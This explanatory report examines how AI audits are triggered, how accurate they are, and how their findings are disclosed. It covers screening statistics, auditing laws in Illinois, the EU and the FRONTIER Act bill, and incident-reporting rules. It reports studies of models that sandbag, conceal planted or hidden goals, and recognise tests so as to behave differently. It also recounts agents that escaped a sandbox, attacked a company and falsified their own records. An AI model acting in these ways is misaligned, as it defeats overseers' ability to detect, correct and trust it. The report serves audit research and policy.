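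A $2,000 automated test would lower the hiring threshold to 1.5%. Having thousands of similar products also makes such a test easier to develop, because auditors can learn from the results and estimate how common each fault is. At that price, most of the remaining cost comes from false alarms, which a second test can reduce.

### Two-stage testing

In two-stage testing, every system takes a quick test, and only those that fail it get a full audit. Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests performed in sequence*, distinguish two simple ways to combine results. Under the "AND" rule, which this two-stage process uses, a case counts as positive only if both tests are positive. This usually reduces false alarms but misses more faults. Under the "OR" rule, one positive test is enough, which usually catches more faults but raises more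 false alarms.

The quick test should therefore miss very few faulty systems, even if it flags many sound ones. Suppose it costs $2,000 and has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. Among the 1,000 systems, it flags 19 of the 20 faulty ones and 196 of the 980 sound ones. Those 215 systems then get a full audit, which costs $50,000 per system and has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. The table compares this two-step approach with using the full audit alone, and assumes that the errors of the two tests are independent.

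| Invented example | Faults found | Sound systems wrongly flagged | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit of all 1,000 | 18 | 9.8 | $50 million |
| Quick test, then 215 full audits | 17.1 | 2 | $12.75 million |
| Full audit of 100 suspected | 9 | 0.9 | $5 million |

The two-stage scheme finds nearly as many faults as auditing everyone at about a quarter of the cost. It finds about eight more faults than auditing only the suspected systems and costs $7.75 million more.

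Fanshawe and colleagues point out that a first test with poor sensitivity harms the whole sequence, however good the second test is, because the missed cases never reach the second test. A complaint works like a first test. In the example, complaints and other warnings identify only half of the faulty systems, while the quick test catches 95%. Regulators could combine the two by ordering a full audit of any system that fails the quick test or draws a serious complaint.

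This compromise depends on someone developing a quick test that catches nearly every problem. Such a test seems realistic for detecting unequal selection rates in hiring. It is much harder to develop for a model that might deceive its auditors, so passing a quick test should not exempt a frontier model from a full audit.

### Repeating the same test

A test that catches 80% of faulty systems would catch 96% if run twice and 99.2% if run three times, provided that its errors are independent. Usually the errors are related. For example, a test made up of short conversations will keep missing a fault that appears only in long ones.

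Suppose the test cannot detect the fault in two of the 20 faulty systems, and a single run misses another two by chance. Three runs would then find just under 18 faults on average, and more runs could not find more than 18. False alarms would increase with each run if their causes varied between runs. If one failure were enough to flag a system, three runs would wrongly flag about 140 of the 980 sound systems.

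*Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis* describes the same effect in medicine. When two tests tend to make the same errors, the second is less sensitive among the people the first one missed, who are the people most in need of a second test.

AI auditors share errors too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine AI models from seven model families judge how one statement related to another, such as whether it followed from it or contradicted it. Kohli estimated the number of independent opinions with this formula, where *k* is the number of judges and *r* is the average correlation between their errors:

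Effective number of judges = *k* ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*]

The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges provided only as much information as 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, adding more judges could never raise that figure above 2.6. All nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, but if their errors had been independent, this would have happened on fewer than one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models, so auditors cannot solve the problem just by using better models.

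Using several different tests can still catch many more faults than using one. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026), five AI models looked for 24 known faults in a set of tests for AI agents. The best model found 54.2% of them, and the five together found 83.3%. Five models as good as the best one, with independent errors, would have found about 98%. Kohli's judges took a majority vote, but here a fault counted as found if any one model found it. This rule catches more faults but also lets in more false alarms.

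Sheshadri and colleagues also found that different methods suit different faults. When their agent could read summaries and transcripts of conversations produced by Petri, an automated auditing program, it recognised models that deferred too much to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with ordinary chat alone. But it recognised models with a planted concern for animal welfare in 37 runs, down from 60. An auditor with money for two tests should usually choose two that work differently.

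### The Wilson and Jungner criteria

Doctors have debated for decades when to test people who feel well. *Neonatal and carrier screening for rare diseases* explains that screening differs from ordinary care because nobody asked for the test. Screening should therefore do more good than harm. In 1968 the World Health Organization published ten principles by Max Wilson and Gunnar Jungner for judging a screening programme. *Historical Appreciation of World Health Organization’s Public Health Paper-34* (Schielen, 2025) traces many of them to earlier American work, which included a warning from around 1950 that screening might spread a false sense of security. The *ISNS General Guidelines for Neonatal Bloodspot Screening 2025* still use the ten principles as their framework for testing newborns.

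The table applies them to bias audits of hiring software and catastrophic-risk audits of frontier models. Its verdicts are judgements based on the laws and practices described in earlier sections.

| Principle | Hiring software | Frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The condition is an important problem | Yes | Yes |
| 2. There is an accepted treatment | Partly, since employers can adjust or drop the software | Partly, since safeguards can fail |
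| 3. Facilities for diagnosis and treatment are available | Mostly | Few qualified auditors |
| 4. There is a recognisable early stage | Yes, in selection data | For some faults, such as weak security |
| 5. There is a suitable test | For unequal selection rates | For some faults |
| 6. The test is acceptable to the population | Many employers avoid it | Developers accept it on their own terms |
| 7. The course of the condition is well understood | Partly | Poorly |
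| 8. There is an agreed policy on whom to treat | No | No |
| 9. The cost is reasonable compared with other care | Probably, if the test is cheap | Probably, given the possible damage |
| 10. Case-finding is a continuing process | Yes, yearly in New York City | Yes, yearly in Illinois from 2028 |

Both kinds of audit do badly on the eighth principle because they let the company decide how to respond to a bad result. New York City's law sets no minimum impact ratio, and under the FRONTIER Act a bad assessment would not by itself stop a developer from selling its model.

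An agreed response to a failed test would still have to fix the fault. Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to admit their planted behaviours, but the models still showed those behaviours. A developer that trains a model to pass a test it failed might similarly teach it to hide the fault. Auditors can guard against this by checking the repair with a different test.

The lack of a remedy also makes testing less worthwhile. If developers fix only one in four of the faults that auditors find, the average benefit of finding one falls from $10 million to $2.5 million, and the threshold in the earlier example rises from 0.9% to 3.4%. Testing the unsuspected systems would then no longer be worthwhile. Legislators who require an audit of every system without requiring companies to fix the faults found may therefore improve safety very little.

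### Overdiagnosis in South Korea

The seventh principle, about understanding the course of a disease, matters because some diseases never do harm. Overdiagnosis means detecting a real condition that would never have caused symptoms or death. It differs from a false alarm because the test result is correct.

South Korea's national cancer screening programme, which began in 1999, did not include thyroid cancer, but clinics offered cheap ultrasound scans that could detect it. *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* reports that new cases rose from 46.6 per 100,000 people in 2006 to 115.0 in 2012, then fell to 63.5 in 2015 after doctors and the public began to worry about overdiagnosis. Mortality did not fluctuate over the same period. People with high incomes had more screening, more diagnoses and more complications from surgery,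 while people with low incomes had higher mortality.

*A decade of thyroidology* describes a study by Ahn and colleagues, who found that regions with more screening also had more thyroid cancer diagnoses, while mortality stayed low and unchanged. The evidence is observational, and *Beyond Overdiagnosis*, a review from July 2026, notes that no randomised trial has confirmed that thyroid screening works. Cutting back on screening may also have risks. *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* found that thyroid cancer mortality was lowest in 2013 and then rose until 2018. The paper calls for research into whether doctors had begun to overlook high-risk patients.

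An AI auditor could overdiagnose too. Suppose a chatbot reveals dangerous information after 40 carefully written prompts, but the same information is in any chemistry textbook. The auditor has found a real weakness in the safeguards, and the developer fixes it with a filter that also blocks questions from nurses and students. The auditor can report another fault found and fixed, although nobody is safer and the chatbot is less useful.

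If faults that draw no complaints tend to be milder, counting faults overstates the case for testing every system. Testing the 900 unsuspected systems finds eight more faults and costs $62.5 million. That is worthwhile if each fault would do $10 million of damage, but not if half of them would do none. However, an AI fault that draws no complaints, such as weak protection against theft, may still be serious. Regulators should therefore judge audits by the harm they prevent, or at least by the severity of the faults they find, rather than by the number of faults.

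### Where the medical comparison breaks down

A tumour affects one patient, but a faulty AI model can run in many products at once. Suppose all 20 faulty systems in the main example inherited their fault from the same underlying model. Auditors who apply the same test to all 20 may then find the fault in every one or in none. They would still find 16 on average, but one time in five they could miss all 20. Once they found the fault in one product, though, they could look for it in every other product that used the model. AFMC's *Chapter 9 Screening*, from a Canadian public health textbook, describes a similar practice called contact tracing, in which health workers look for people who have been close to a known case. Tracing shared models could find faults in products that had drawn no suspicion, but it would need a record of which products use which model.

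Developers can also change a model overnight, while most of the diseases that doctors screen for develop slowly. Suppose a system passes the test, which leaves a 0.4% chance that it is faulty, and its developer then updates it every month. If each update has a 0.5% chance of introducing the fault, the chance of a fault rises to about 6% after a year, three times the average before testing. A yearly audit would be too infrequent for this system, unless the auditor also ran a quick test after each update.

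Unlike blood samples, some AI models may behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers can train them to pass it. An auditor who measured a test's sensitivity on ordinary models could therefore overestimate how well it detects a deceptive one, which may be the most dangerous model in the class.

Researchers can test how well auditors detect faults by planting them in copies of a model, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Doctors cannot test a scan this way, because they cannot give people cancer. A regulator could include some of these copies, along with sound ones, among the systems it sends to auditors, and use the results to measure the auditors' sensitivity and specificity. But those figures would depend on how the researchers planted the faults. With the best tool, the auditing agent found the planted behaviour in more than 80% of runs when a model had learned it from written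 descriptions, but did much worse when the model had learned it from example conversations.

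## Why a passed audit can give false reassurance

Suppose that what people know about a model before an audit suggests a 30% chance of a serious hidden fault. The auditors' test finds half of such faults (a sensitivity of 50%) and passes 95% of sound models. If the model passes, the formula from the previous section gives the chance that it is faulty anyway:

0.3 × 0.5 ÷ (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 18%

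Passing the audit is evidence that a model doesn't have the fault, but nearly one in five models that pass would still have it. If the audit caught 80% of faulty models, that figure would fall to 8%. The share an audit actually catches can be much lower than anyone involved believes.

### What a run of clean tests proves

An auditor who runs a test many times without seeing a failure can put an upper limit on how often the model fails. If the true failure rate is *q*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance drops to 5% when *q* is about 3/*n*, so the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.3%. A model that holds 100 million conversations could fail 300,000 times within that limit.

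Audit trials are rarely independent. If the 1,000 trials consist of 50 prompts run 20 times each, and the model always handles a given prompt the same way, the auditor has only 50 independent trials. The upper limit on the failure rate then rises to about 6%, and it doubles to about 12% if the grading software misses half of the failures.

The limit also applies only to the kind of situation the auditor sampled. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, checked whether 17 text models and six speech models would admit to being AI. When users asked directly, the text models did so between 8% and 92% of the time. The wording of the question explained 26–37% of the variation in the answers, while the choice of model explained 10–18%. An auditor who used a single wording could easily pass a model that would fail with a different one.

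Even a very large, realistic sample can miss a rare disaster. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) points out that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of a million.

An auditor can also examine one part of a company thoroughly and miss a danger elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from a single component an abstraction error. For example, a model might refuse every dangerous request while its developer stores the weights where a thief could copy them. The outside investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face could not have cleared OpenAI's safeguards, because the agreed questions did not cover them.

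### Abilities that the test does not bring out

A model can pass a test for a dangerous ability by concealing that it has it, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to see whether auditors could detect this. A red team trained five models, two of which performed below their true ability on some tests. The red team could also give any of the five odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. A password unlocked the hidden abilities, so the researchers could confirm that the two models had them.

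A blue team of three or four people then tried to work out which of the five models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity, it classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that were not. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it classified two correctly, while random guessing would typically get two or three right.

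Training on a single worked example was enough to bring out the sandbagging models' full performance. But training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this kind of training to remove possible sandbagging, which is easier than detecting it.

These results come from one blue team and ten models, counting a practice round, so they don't give a reliable error rate. The red team also trained the behaviour in deliberately, which is closer to what a dishonest developer would do than to a model picking up a habit by accident. An accidental habit might be easier to detect.

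### The search for a hidden goal

Auditors have a harder task when they don't know what kind of fault to look for. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a model to have a goal and keep it secret, and challenged teams of researchers to find it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the model's weights and training data uncovered the goal, but the team that could only send the model questions through an API, the interface that software customers use, did not. A developer that had offered only API access could have truthfully announced that outside experts had looked for a hidden goal and found none.

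People can play this game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, from July 2025, describes repeating the game with AI agents as the auditors. An agent that could chat with the model, analyse its training data and inspect its internal workings found the goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

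If these agents passed 95% of sound models, a clean report from one agent would lower a 30% chance of a fault only to about 28%, and a clean report from the pooled agents would lower it to about 21%. Anthropic developed the agents on the same game it used to score them, so the rates may not hold for other models.

To win in the replay, the agents needed tools for searching the training data and reading the model's internals, but such deep access does not always help. Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with planted behaviours, and on these models, tools for reading internals did worse overall than tools that sent the model many varied prompts. One internal tool, meant to push models towards honest answers, cut the agent's success rate from about 36% to 22%. Sometimes the agent barely used a tool, could not tell useful results from noise, or failed to turn good evidence into a theory.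 So a reader who learns that an auditor "had full access" knows what the auditor could have examined, but not how well the auditor used that access.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it and behaves differently. Models often recognise tests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-5.2 sort records of its own activity into tests and real use. It labelled at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It recognised most of the tests from obvious signs, such as exam-style questions.

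*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) compared how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. Its measure, AUROC, is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored highest in its family. The researchers asked the models directly, so the scores do not measure how often models think about tests unprompted.

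A model that recognises a test may still behave normally. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study of 25 models in which only five had a "compliance gap" above 1%. This gap is the difference in how often a model complies with requests when it thinks it is being observed and when it thinks it isn't. The paper also cites a study that found only a limited effect on behaviour when models said they were being tested. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

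An auditor may be unable to tell whether a particular pass is fake, though the evidence does not show that most are. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) because its output too often included statements that it was being tested. The refusal was more informative than a pass would have been.

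Newer models may not give auditors this warning. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude models the same tasks while varying the user's identity across 280 options. Claude Sonnet 5 was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said when the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user. When the user was a researcher who leads work on Claude's character, it was 5 points less confident and also less suspicious of borderline requests.

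These effects are small, and Zhong and colleagues did not find them obviously harmful. But in a comparison of 24 models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 changed their behaviour but mentioned the user's identity or a test in under 2% of their reasoning records. An auditor who read those records for signs that the model had recognised the user or a test would usually find none.

### What access, data and compute each buy

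Developers can also mislead auditors by controlling the evidence they see. In a November 2026 study, Goyal and colleagues measured how much three resources help an auditor with this and other problems: access to the model's internals, question-and-answer data, and compute, which they measured by the size of the auditing program.

For each of three tasks, the researchers trained a small neural network to act as the auditor. At the lowest level of access, it received only the model's answer. Higher levels added the numerical scores or word probabilities behind the answer, then the layers of internal calculation, starting with those nearest the output. The researchers ran every combination of access, data and compute 64 times. The first two tasks used small classifiers, models that sort cases into two groups.

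| Audit task | Models audited | More access | More data | More compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between average predictions for two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | Cut the error by 0.01–0.03 | Cut the error by 0.04–0.10 with larger auditing networks | Cut the error by 0.02–0.10 |
| Detect answers the developer took from a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | Raised AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helped up to about 100 questions per model | Rarely helped |
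| Detect lies by a language model | 4 language models | First internal layer added 0.13 to AUROC, later ones at most 0.01 each | Added 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them | Added at most 0.035 with the most data |

The gap between two groups is a difference between averages of the model's answers, so more answers improve the estimate and access to the model's internals adds little. But an auditor who saw only the final answers could do no better than guess whether they had been switched, however many free queries the developer offered, because the developer had chosen each false answer to look plausible.

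In lie detection, access to a model's internal layers can partly make up for having fewer transcripts. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the auditor's AUROC was 0.90. With 100 transcripts and one layer it was 0.92, and with 3,000 transcripts and one layer it was 0.98. A developer that wants to protect its trade secrets could therefore reveal a single layer and still give the auditor most of the benefit of full access.

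But the lie detectors had learned from models instructed to deceive. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on lies of that kind and only 0.67 on other kinds, such as a model feigning ignorance because the user had stated a harmful purpose. The detector for the model Llama scored 0.49 on one kind of lie, no better than guessing. More training data usually made the detectors slightly worse at spotting unfamiliar lies. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score would be far too confident in a pass.

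The study is better evidence of which resources matter for each task than of how often real audits would succeed. Two of the tasks used tiny models, and the auditing networks learned from labelled examples, which real auditors often lack.

It also leaves out access to staff. *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (Krywko, 2026) quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He considers access to people the main requirement, because auditors given a million documents can get as little done as auditors given none.

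### Systems that change after the audit

A passed audit describes a system only as it was when tested. Williams and colleagues tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across several GPT-5 releases. The typical change in a misbehaviour's rate was larger during the life of a release than between releases, although the largest changes tended to come with new releases. OpenAI had adjusted the models' standing instructions and other settings during this period, so the models themselves may not have caused all of the variation. An auditor who retested only at each new release would have missed much of it.

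The tools connected to a model can also make a test differ from real use. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test environment and the real product.

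### When a pass increases harm

Readers can conclude more from an accurate result than it supports. Williams and colleagues, for instance, found no new type of misbehaviour in real conversations with GPT-5.4, but they aimed to detect only types that occurred in at least about 3 in 100,000 conversations. Someone who read the result as "no misbehaviour" would overlook the known types and any new types below that rate.

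Overconfidence can make an audit do more harm than good. Let *S* be the sensitivity, and suppose that developers repair every fault the auditors find. A share of 1 − *S* of the faults remains. If people then use the systems that passed *k* times as much as before, and harm grows in proportion to use, the audit multiplies the expected harm by *k* × (1 − *S*). Harm therefore rises when:

*k* > 1 ÷ (1 − *S*)

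The table assumes a 30% chance of a fault before the audit and a specificity of 95%.

| Sensitivity | Chance of a fault after a pass | Harm rises if use grows more than |
|---|---|---|
| 13% (one agent in the hidden-goal game) | 28% | 1.15 times |
| 36% (chat-only agent of Sheshadri and colleagues) | 22% | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 18% | 2 times |
| 80% | 8% | 5 times |
| 95% | 2% | 20 times |

Extra use also brings benefits, so an audit that increases harm may still be worthwhile overall. But the thresholds are lower if developers don't repair every fault that auditors find. If sensitivity is 50%, developers repair only a quarter of the faults found, and the other systems that failed stay in use as before, harm rises once people use the passed systems more than 1.25 times as much.

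Less caution increases the harm from a system's remaining faults, just as more use does. If a hospital's doctors stop checking a chatbot's advice because it passed an audit, each remaining fault could do twice as much harm even if the hospital doesn't use the chatbot more.

It is uncertain whether people respond this strongly. Taylor, Sheshadri, Goyal and their colleagues measured what auditors can detect and did not study how customers respond. But Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will increase use by giving people the confidence to deploy frontier AI in high-stakes settings, and they recommend that governments require audits when buying systems for health and defence. If a hospital buys only audited systems, it will not use a system at all before it passes, but may then use it as much as it needs.

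Scholl's comparison with credit ratings is weaker evidence. He writes that banks, at least, knew the risks, so the ratings did not fool everyone who relied on them. Regulators could collect better evidence by recording how much customers use and supervise a system before and after its audit result comes out.

### Assurance levels, expiry dates and unannounced tests

Stating how much the auditor took on trust can help prevent overconfidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for this purpose. They recommend the first as a baseline for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Second-level auditors see more confidential information than first-level auditors, rely less on the company's statements and consider risks across the whole company.

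Readers cannot tell from an assurance level what share of faults the auditor would find. A second-level audit could still miss half of them, and an impressive label might increase use of the system more than the extra scrutiny reduces its faults. Auditors could publish the share of planted faults they found alongside the level, so that buyers could judge both.

Brundage and colleagues also want each finding to list the assumptions it depends on and to lapse automatically when one of them no longer holds. A fixed expiry date is easier for a buyer to check, but a developer can change a model the day after the audit. A certificate could do both by naming the version and tools the auditor tested, setting an expiry date, and requiring a new test after a major change. The developer would then have to report changes promptly, or the certificate would stay in force without justification.

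Expiry dates don't solve the problem of models recognising tests. Chiodo says auditors must find a way to sample a model when it does not recognise that it is being observed. OpenAI's deployment simulation comes close to this. The researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove the last reply and have the new model write its own. Williams and colleagues found that signs of test recognition were then within 2.6 times their rate in real use. When the frequency of a type of banned content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method correctly predicted whether it rose or fell in 92% of cases, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

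For GPT-5.4, the method's forecasts were no better overall than assuming that each misbehaviour would stay as common as in the previous model. OpenAI's staff tested the method only on the company's own models. Outside auditors seldom have recent private conversations to use. With a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, the method identified the better-behaved of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

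Jacob Steinhardt, who leads the research lab Transluce, told Krywko that auditors cannot anticipate new problems by sampling random conversations. Simulation before release partly addresses this problem. According to Williams and colleagues, it would have revealed the calculator behaviour before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it. But simulation covers only situations that users had already brought to older models, so auditors still need tests designed to provoke rare and dangerous behaviour, even though a model can recognise those tests more easily.

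### How the danger depends on the trigger

A developer that starts its own audits can commission several and publish only the best result. Suppose it pays for three audits, each with a sensitivity of 50%, and their errors are independent. A faulty model has an 88% chance of passing at least one. If the public learns only of that pass, its estimate of the chance of a fault should fall from 30% to 27%, rather than to the 18% justified by passing a single audit. Developers could make their passes more credible by announcing each audit before it begins, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

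A pass is less reassuring when a complaint led to the audit, because the system was already under suspicion and the auditor may look only for the fault in the complaint. A company could show that its chatbot no longer recommends a dangerous dose of one medicine, then advertise that an audit had cleared it, even though the same weakness still affects its advice on other medicines.

Regulators can reduce some of these risks because they can demand more evidence and, under the EU's rules, prevent the developer from seeing what they test. But the public may mistake an official decision for a passed audit. When the US government lifted its restrictions on Claude Fable 5, customers might have concluded that the model was now safe, although the government never explained its decision.

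In a class-wide audit, most systems are not under suspicion. If a system had a 5% chance of a fault before the audit, a pass on the same test would lower it to 2.7%. However, developers know when the audit is due and may learn what it contains, and a fault that the standard test misses can remain in every product. If an industry's audits detect half of all faults and customers double their use of its products because all of them have passed, the extra use cancels the reduction in harm.

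Use might grow less than that, since passing an audit gives customers no reason to prefer a product if all its competitors passed too. Lawmakers can reduce the remaining danger by having auditors change some of the tests each year and keep the new ones secret until the audit begins.

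## Who is told about an audit and its findings

Whether to keep new tests secret until an audit begins is one of several decisions about who is told what. The trigger for an audit determines whether anyone looks for a fault. Once an auditor finds one, the people who hear about it decide whether anyone else can act on it. A hospital, for example, won't know to stop relying on a faulty chatbot until somebody tells it about the fault.

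### Who knows that an audit is coming

A developer that hires its own auditor, as Illinois's SB 315 requires, always knows when the audit will take place. It needs some notice to set up a secure room, gather records and free staff to answer questions, but it only needs to know the date. If Larkfield AI, the invented company, hears in January that auditors will arrive on 1 March, the auditors can wait until that morning to name the ten safety decisions they want to examine.

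A developer can also learn what auditors suspect by watching them work. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) lets a developer make auditors read documents on its premises and forbid them to copy files or take notes. These restrictions reduce the risk of leaks, but they let the company see which files the auditors keep asking for. European Commission officials can make a developer switch off logging to avoid this problem, but the Illinois audit rules don't give auditors that power.

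The FRONTIER Act would allow audits with less warning. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could demand an extra assessment of a very large developer at any time and send the order directly to a licensed IVO. The developer might first learn of the assessment when the IVO asked for access.

The public can't notice a missing audit unless it knows which companies must be audited. Employers in New York City can stay silent because outsiders don't know who uses hiring software. The FRONTIER Act would help by having the Under Secretary publish a list of registered large developers. SB 315 and the federal compliance audit both require a developer to retain an auditor every year and to publish within 30 days of receiving the report, but neither sets a deadline for the auditor to finish, so an audit could still run long without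 the public knowing. IVOs, by contrast, would have to report at least every six months.

### Who sees the full report

In Illinois, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report. It sends the same redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. If those officials ask to see the report itself, the developer must give them access "with redactions". The company therefore chooses what both the state and the public see, within the law's limits on redactions. The law also exempts any unredacted report held by officials from freedom of information requests, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some, perhaps through an investigation.

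Suppose Larkfield's auditor discovers on 1 March 2028 that a thief could copy the company's model weights, and delivers the report on 1 April. Larkfield has until 1 May to publish the report and can black out the paragraph about this weakness to protect its cybersecurity. It must describe the kind of information it removed and why, so officials would learn that something about security was missing. The audit rules don't require the auditor to warn officials sooner, and Larkfield can bind the auditor to confidentiality.

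The FRONTIER Act is inconsistent about who sees the full report of a compliance audit. One clause gives the Under Secretary and the US Attorney General only a redacted report, even on request. Another requires a developer that redacts a publication to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. If both clauses stand, the Under Secretary would see the full report, but the Attorney General, who brings the lawsuits, would not. The bill is clearer about IVO assessments. The Under Secretary would receive the full report at the same time as the developer, and the Attorney General could ask for it and the supporting material.

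The EU's Digital Services Act lets a platform remove confidential or dangerous material from the audit report it publishes. A platform that does so must send the complete report to the European Commission and its national regulator, with its reasons for each removal.

| | SB 315 audit | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, IVO assessment | Digital Services Act audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
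| Who receives the full report first | Developer | Developer | Developer and Under Secretary | Platform |
| What officials see | Redacted report | Unclear, as two clauses conflict | Full report | Full report |
| Deadline for publication | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days | Three months |
| Must the company publish its response to the findings? | No | No | No | Yes |

The 30-day rule is faster, but European readers also learn what the platform did about the auditor's recommendations. A very large developer would have to explain its fixes to the IVO and the Under Secretary, but not to its customers. The EU's AI Act has no comparable publication rule for high-risk systems. A company that assesses its own hiring software keeps the technical documents for regulators but does not have to publish them.

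### What redactions can hide

SB 315 allows redactions necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The FRONTIER Act also allows redactions to protect a developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms". An audit of safeguards is largely about such mechanisms, so a developer could try to redact most of the report on this ground alone.

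For IVO assessments, the bill limits redactions to what is "reasonably necessary". The Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could challenge a redaction as too broad. The Under Secretary would then have 30 days to review it, and could read the original if necessary. The bill provides no such review for compliance audits. Customers and researchers could not request a review in either case, although they have to rely on the public version.

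The developer also writes the summary, which is all that many people will read. If an auditor listed 12 departures from a company's framework, the company might write that it had "substantially complied, with some areas for improvement". SB 315 forbids large developers to make materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, which rules out a plainly dishonest summary but perhaps not a merely flattering one. The FRONTIER Act's ban on false statements by developers covers their reports on new models but not audit summaries. Having the auditor write the summary would be an easy improvement to both.

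Neither SB 315 nor the FRONTIER Act makes redactions expire. Larkfield could fix its weak security in June 2028 and never publish the redacted paragraph, even though thieves could no longer use it. SB 315 requires the developer to keep the unredacted report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterwards, so restoring the text would be easy.

### What counts as an incident

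The routine audits in SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act can be months apart, so officials also need incident reports to learn of dangers in between. California's SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
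- a model's use of deception against its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

The last of these does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that New York and Illinois use the same definition. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), considers the three state laws a de facto national standard, so any gap in the definition matters well beyond California.

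From January 2027, Illinois will require frontier developers to report an incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe it has occurred, while California generally allows 15 days. If a developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, Illinois will require it to tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. Both states' deadlines apply only to events that meet the legal definition of an incident. In either state, the first report need only give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a plain description.

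Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, an official at California's Office of Emergency Services, told state legislators on 10 August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold". The attack had caused no known deaths or injuries and far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the clause on deception could still have applied.

Arnold and Llerena examined that clause in July. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, but nobody outside the company could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The exception for evaluations is worded more narrowly than KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* suggests in treating it as decisive. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking skill, and Arnold and Llerena argue that it had not set out to provoke an attack on a real company. They considered "materially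 increased catastrophic risk" the hardest requirement to meet, because the attack did limited financial damage and was far from a mass disaster.

Snow spoke 16 days before the outside investigators reported that some agents had falsified their own records. That finding strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but does little to settle whether there was a catastrophic risk. A developer has to judge both deception and catastrophic risk before anyone else has seen the evidence. Arnold and Llerena object that incident reports are supposed to produce this information, so the law should not require a company to have it before it reports. They would make an incident reportable if it was unexpected, showed advanced abilities in an area such as hacking or biology, or exposed a security failure.

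Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack. SB 1047 would also have required annual third-party audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could defeat another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI did not ask, in the quoted passage, for developers to tell that organisation.

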